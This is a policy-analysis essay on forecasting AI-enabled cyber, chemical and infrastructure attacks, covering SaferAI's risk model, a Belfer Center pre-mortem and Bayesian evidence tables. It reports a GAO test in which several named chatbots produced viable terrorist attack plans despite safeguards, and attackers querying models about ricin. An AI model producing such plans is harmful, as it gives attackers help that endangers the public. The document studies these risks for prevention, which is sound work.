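Detailed stories can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario depends on ten events, each with an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its overall chance is only about 11 per cent. Carpenter and colleagues think separate underwriting would restrain excessive pessimism, and it might, if the underwriters are willing to give a well-written story a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the method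 can't remove the deepest uncertainty, since some catastrophes will remain unimagined. A detailed story about a successful attack might also give an attacker ideas, so organisations would have to keep some of their best work private.

### Models of AI cyber misuse

SaferAI's work is the most detailed published attempt to estimate how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks. It covers nine scenarios, from simple email fraud to state espionage, and splits the number of attempts into two parts:

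Yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using past incidents and security companies' reports. They broke each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assumed an attacker must complete every step. They then asked experts how each factor would change if an AI model could solve problems of a certain difficulty on two public hacking tests. A computer drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total.

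AI available in autumn 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. A model able to solve every problem on the tests would increase it further. Models have improved so much since autumn 2025 that the higher estimates are probably closer to the current situation. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, which fits the idea that AI could make attacks more numerous and more likely to succeed.

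Two of the scenarios concern sabotage of infrastructure by attackers one level below the most capable state operations. The estimates for large facilities depended on whether AI could help with sophisticated break-ins, which were the bottleneck. AI of late 2025 could not help meaningfully, but a model that had mastered the tests probably could. More attackers would then try large facilities, although successful attacks on them would increase less than those on small facilities.

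SaferAI got these infrastructure estimates from copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that played the part of different experts. The nine human specialists worked only on ransomware against small companies, and the estimates for the other eight scenarios all came from simulated experts, with one human specialist checking for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The total increase in risk could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the simulated ones.

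Oddly, the simulated experts' estimates also made AI appear to *reduce* the risk in two scenarios, including state espionage. The researchers attribute this partly to clumsy AI tools getting in the way of skilled hackers, and partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original data supported. The second explanation is a fault in the method, so the apparent reduction is not good evidence that AI lowers the risk.

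Rare disasters are difficult to capture in such a model. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion, the average is about $101 million, and nearly all of it comes from one attack. A small error in how often that attack occurs would change the average a lot. The model also leaves out new defences and assumes that attackers can use everything the AI can do. SaferAI says nobody should use its exact numbers to make decisions yet. Its infrastructure scenarios cover attacks on one facility at a time, so they don't estimate the risk of a coordinated attack on hundreds.

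Better records would make the risk easier to judge. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a common database of past cyber operations, because existing information is scattered across incident reports and case studies that describe events inconsistently. A database would still contain few failed operations, since attackers don't publish them and victims often don't notice them.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

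In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out which decisions led to it. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) use this method in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* to study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. The paper, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, co-wrote the paper.

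In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The article defines a major event much as California's law does, as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper's prediction covers both chemical and infrastructure attacks, and investigators could check it if they recovered the attackers' devices. It is a fairly safe prediction because it excludes only closed models with good safeguards.

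Casper says open models stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might appear around Christmas 2026. This is his most specific expectation. He also says that models not much stronger than these might be enough for large numbers of agents to attack important infrastructure together. That second claim is much less certain. If GovAI is right about operational capacity, the agents would also have to cope with many different facilities, and Casper's examples of recent hacking don't show agents doing this.

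Casper is more cautious about chemical and biological attacks, because researchers publish less about them and no major incident has occurred. He says that people involved in an attack in India consulted models about making toxic compounds such as ricin. The case suggests that some attackers are interested in using models this way, but it doesn't show that the answers helped them.

Casper sees "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now", and says that something will happen eventually. No observation could refute the second claim, and two years without an incident would not clearly refute the first. A probability for each year would be easier to check.

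The low threshold also matters when comparing the paper with other work. At GovAI's cost per person, a blackout that left one million people without power for a week would cost about $1 billion. The first "major" event could therefore be a blackout costing one-hundredth as much as GovAI's main scenario. That would be a serious attack, but would not show that anyone could black out half a country.

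### Which observations should change the estimate

An alarming observation is not always informative. It should raise an estimate only if it is more likely when the risk is high than when the risk is low. In terms of odds:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the risk is high ÷ chance if the risk is low)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI already gives small groups serious help with chemical weapons. An observation that is four times as likely if this is true as if it is false changes the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. The estimate stays at 10 per cent if the observation is equally likely either way.

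Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that on 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office said ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks in a test, including strikes on the grid. This is clear evidence that safeguards can fail. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could carry out the plans, because a capable model would probably write convincing ones whether or not anyone could. High scores on multiple-choice tests, lists of toxic molecules and precautionary designations are weak evidence of that ability for the same reason.

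For chemical weapons, the most informative observations concern practical work and attackers' choices.

| What to watch | Should raise concern | Should lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trials with harmless substances | AI clearly increases the success of beginners or people with a little training | A trial large enough to detect a doubling finds little difference with current models |
| Recorded attempts | Someone with little training makes a working weapon, using help from AI that was hard to find elsewhere | People with good access to AI keep failing at the physical stages |
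| Terrorist groups' choices | Groups that already use AI begin to seek chemicals or recruit chemists | They keep using AI for guns, bombs and drones |
| Controls on materials | Suppliers fill suspicious orders in official tests | Suppliers reliably question or report them |

A well-designed trial would probably provide the best evidence, because it compares people with and without AI. A real attack would be more alarming but harder to interpret, since investigators would have to work out what the attacker could have done without AI.

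Evidence that a group had turned to chemical weapons because of AI would also deserve a lot of weight, since it would be surprising. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that many predicted uses of AI by terrorists remain hypothetical, and agrees with CSIS that terrorists favour cheap technology. Boko Haram's record mostly fits this view, although former members told Juelich that AI played an important part in learning to weaponise drones. This use of AI to adopt a method new to the group is a modest reason for concern, even though drones are much easier to obtain than nerve agents.

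Another break-in at one company should change the estimate of the risk to the grid very little. It is more useful to look at how large an attack is, how much the affected sites differ from one another, and how long the power stays off.

| What to watch | Should raise concern | Should lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on simulated power systems | Agents cause a lasting blackout across many different sites that people are defending | Agents keep failing when defenders respond or the sites differ |
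| Real intrusions | A small group keeps access to the control systems of dozens of power companies | Companies find intruders early and warn one another |
| Real attacks | An attack has the intended physical effect at several different kinds of facility at once | Attacks stop only single small plants or affect many identical ones |
| Recovery | Power stays off for days because attackers hinder repairs | Crews restore power within hours in realistic exercises and real attacks |

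Most of these observations are about attackers who cannot yet carry out such an attack. For a state that may already be able to cause a long blackout, the start of a war matters more than a higher AI test score. The same evidence can therefore justify more concern about small groups but not about states.

It helps to decide in advance what each trial result would mean. Otherwise worried people can dismiss a reassuring result because the models were old, and sceptics a worrying one because the laboratory was too well equipped. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be numerical, even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when the risk is approaching one. It recommends Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of different events so that new evidence about one updates the others.

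Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how the results of a future biology trial would change their estimates of the risk of an epidemic. If 25 per cent of people with AI completed the core tasks and 5 per cent of those without it did, the median estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Researchers could ask the same question about a chemistry trial before anyone runs it. They could also ask grid engineers how their estimates would change if AI agents blacked out a simulated region with defenders present.
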